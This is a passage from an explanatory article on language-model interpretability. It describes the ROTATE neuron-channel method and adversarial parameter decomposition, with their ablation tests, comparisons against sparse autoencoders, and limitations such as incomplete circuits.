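Here z_t is the projection's value for token t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. If half of 1,000 tokens had the value 1 and the other half −1, the kurtosis would be 1. If one token had the value 10 and the others 0, it would be about 998. The researchers tested the idea on neurons that an earlier study had linked to single concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers.

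ROTATE finds a neuron's channels one at a time:

1. Start from the neuron's weight vector w and search for a rotated vector v that minimises −λ · log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v). The first term favours a few large token values, the last part keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance between them.
2. Save v as a channel, and exclude its most extreme tokens from later calculations of kurtosis.
3. Repeat. The researchers ran 50 rounds for each weight vector.

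Without the second step, the search would keep finding the same channel. A much simpler method, taking the highest-ranked tokens of the original projection in successive batches, produced descriptions that did no better than chance.

To test whether a channel controls part of a neuron's behaviour, the researchers removed it from the weights:

w_ablated = w − (w · v) v

where v has length 1. Suppose w = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). Removing the channel leaves (0, 4). For the input (2, 0), the weighted sum falls from 6 to 0, while for (0, 2) it stays at 8.

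They applied this to the gate weights of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each neuron, they took the 1,000 inputs with the highest activations and assigned each to its best-matching channel. Removing that channel brought the activation close to zero, while removing another channel usually left it almost unchanged. The procedure makes this result somewhat more likely, because an input's best-matching channel is likely to contribute a lot to its weighted sum. But it doesn't guarantee that the activation will almost disappear, or that other channels will have so little effect.

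The researchers tested output channels differently, because an active neuron writes all of them at once. They gave the model a prompt in which every item appears twice, such as "cat → cat", inserted the neuron's output vector as another item, and let the model continue. They then counted the generated tokens that were among a channel's top 50. Removing that channel from the vector reduced these tokens by 87 to 90 per cent on average. Removing a different channel increased them by 14 to 24 per cent on average, but with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so the channels were less independent than the averages suggest.

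The researchers also tested descriptions of the channels, which a language model wrote from each channel's top tokens and activating texts. In the sentence test, they checked whether new sentences matching a description activated the neuron more than neutral ones did. In the matching test, a language model had to pick the correct channel's description for an activating text from five options, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For comparison, they used the sparse autoencoder features closest to the neuron's weights.

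| Model and layer | Sentence test, channels | Sentence test, best autoencoder result | Matching test, channels | Matching test, best autoencoder result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

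Channels did better in every case, but at least 40 per cent of them failed the sentence test in three of the four layers. The matching test also failed for 40 to 51 per cent of the texts, all of which were among the neuron's top 1,000.

Combining a neuron's channels into one description worked best for texts below the neuron's highest activations. On texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a judge model chose these descriptions over those of Choi and colleagues in 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's finding that descriptions of a unit's top examples miss much of what the unit does.

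ROTATE can separate the meanings of one neuron, but it doesn't identify computations that several neurons share. It would split neuron 2 in the three-neuron layer into pouring and dairy farming without showing that neuron 1 also takes part in pouring. It also finds only concepts that show up as groups of tokens, so it would probably reveal little about entropy neurons, whose projections are almost flat.

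### Splitting the weights of a whole model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, don't start from neurons at all. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U, so its output for an input x is U · (V · x). In an MLP's output weight matrix, a neuron is also such a part, with U equal to w_out and V zero everywhere except at the neuron's own position. The method allows V to include many neurons, so one part can represent a computation that those neurons share, and one neuron can belong to many parts.

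The researchers, mostly from the company Goodfire and the research programme MATS, applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the parts to add up to nearly the original weights, while keeping the number needed for any one input small. They allowed for 38,912 parts, and the trained decomposition used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, at each token position.

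Allowing up to four times as many parts hardly changed how many were used. By contrast, larger sparse autoencoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, which makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

### Active parts and necessary parts

A part of this kind can be "active" in two senses. Its local activation measures how strongly it responds to its input:

local activation = ‖U‖ · (V · x)

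A part's causal importance is a number from 0 to 1 that describes whether the part is needed for the model's final output at that position. At 0, removing some or all of the part should leave the output unchanged, and at 1, the part must be kept. A separate network learns to predict these values.

A part can have a high local activation and a causal importance of 0. Suppose it raises the weighted sum z of a ReLU neuron from −5 to −3. The neuron's activation is zero either way, so removing the part changes nothing later in the network. Training may never have required the part to be inactive on such inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many interactions of this kind, because directions in superposition overlap. Activation and effect can therefore still differ when researchers explain other units instead of neurons.

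Causal importance also depends on which parts are removed together. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the unnecessary parts at once could class both as unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the logit by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed, fully or partly, which makes both parts in this example important.

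There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training the researchers used random combinations and also searched for harmful ones. The search, which is the "adversarial" part of the method, starts with one set of partial removals and adjusts it step by step to change the model's output as much as possible.

### How far the decomposition holds

With all the parts included, the model's loss on new text was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the parts with a causal importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The parts that the method classes as unimportant therefore still improve the model's predictions.

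More seriously, the search for harmful combinations showed that removing only supposedly unimportant parts can change the predictions completely. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the new predictions are identical to the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible attack. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel out, but an adversary who removes all the downward ones raises the logit by 50. No ordinary use of the model would produce such a selection. How much resistance to require is an open question, though they believe their method should achieve more than it does.

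Whether a few parts of a model seem to explain its prediction can depend on the test. After "The princess lost", the model gives *her* a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found that keeping only six parts raised this to 0.895. Some of the six carry information about the word *princess* forward, and the rest respond to *lost* and promote a pronoun. But when the search could choose which of the other parts to remove, the probability of *her* fell below 0.0005.

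A circuit chosen to resist such searches had 150 parts. A harmful combination still lowered the probability to 0.443, so even the larger circuit was incomplete. The six parts are enough to produce *her*, but they don't account for the parts that normally prevent other predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same weakness. With their two scores, Arora and colleagues test two important combinations, ablating everything outside the circuit and ablating only the circuit, but they don't test partial ablations or search for harmful ones. The 100 to 200 neurons in their agreement circuit may therefore be only some of those involved. Nobody appears to have applied the adversarial test to that circuit, and it's unclear how strict such a test should be for neurons.

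Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to edit the model by changing a part that was important at the start of emoticons. They changed its U so that it would promote *o*, turning the emoticons into surprised faces. This worked, but it also affected other text. A conventional fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance between changing the emoticons and leaving other text alone. The researchers had picked the task because the model seemed to have parts dedicated to it, so the result is weak evidence of how easily one could edit other behaviours.

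Not all the parts have a single meaning, either. In some decompositions, one part seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether V · x was strongly positive or strongly negative. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this, but it did not entirely remove the problem. One of the six parts in the *princess* example is active on female names and other words associated with women, but also in unrelated contexts, some apparently scientific.
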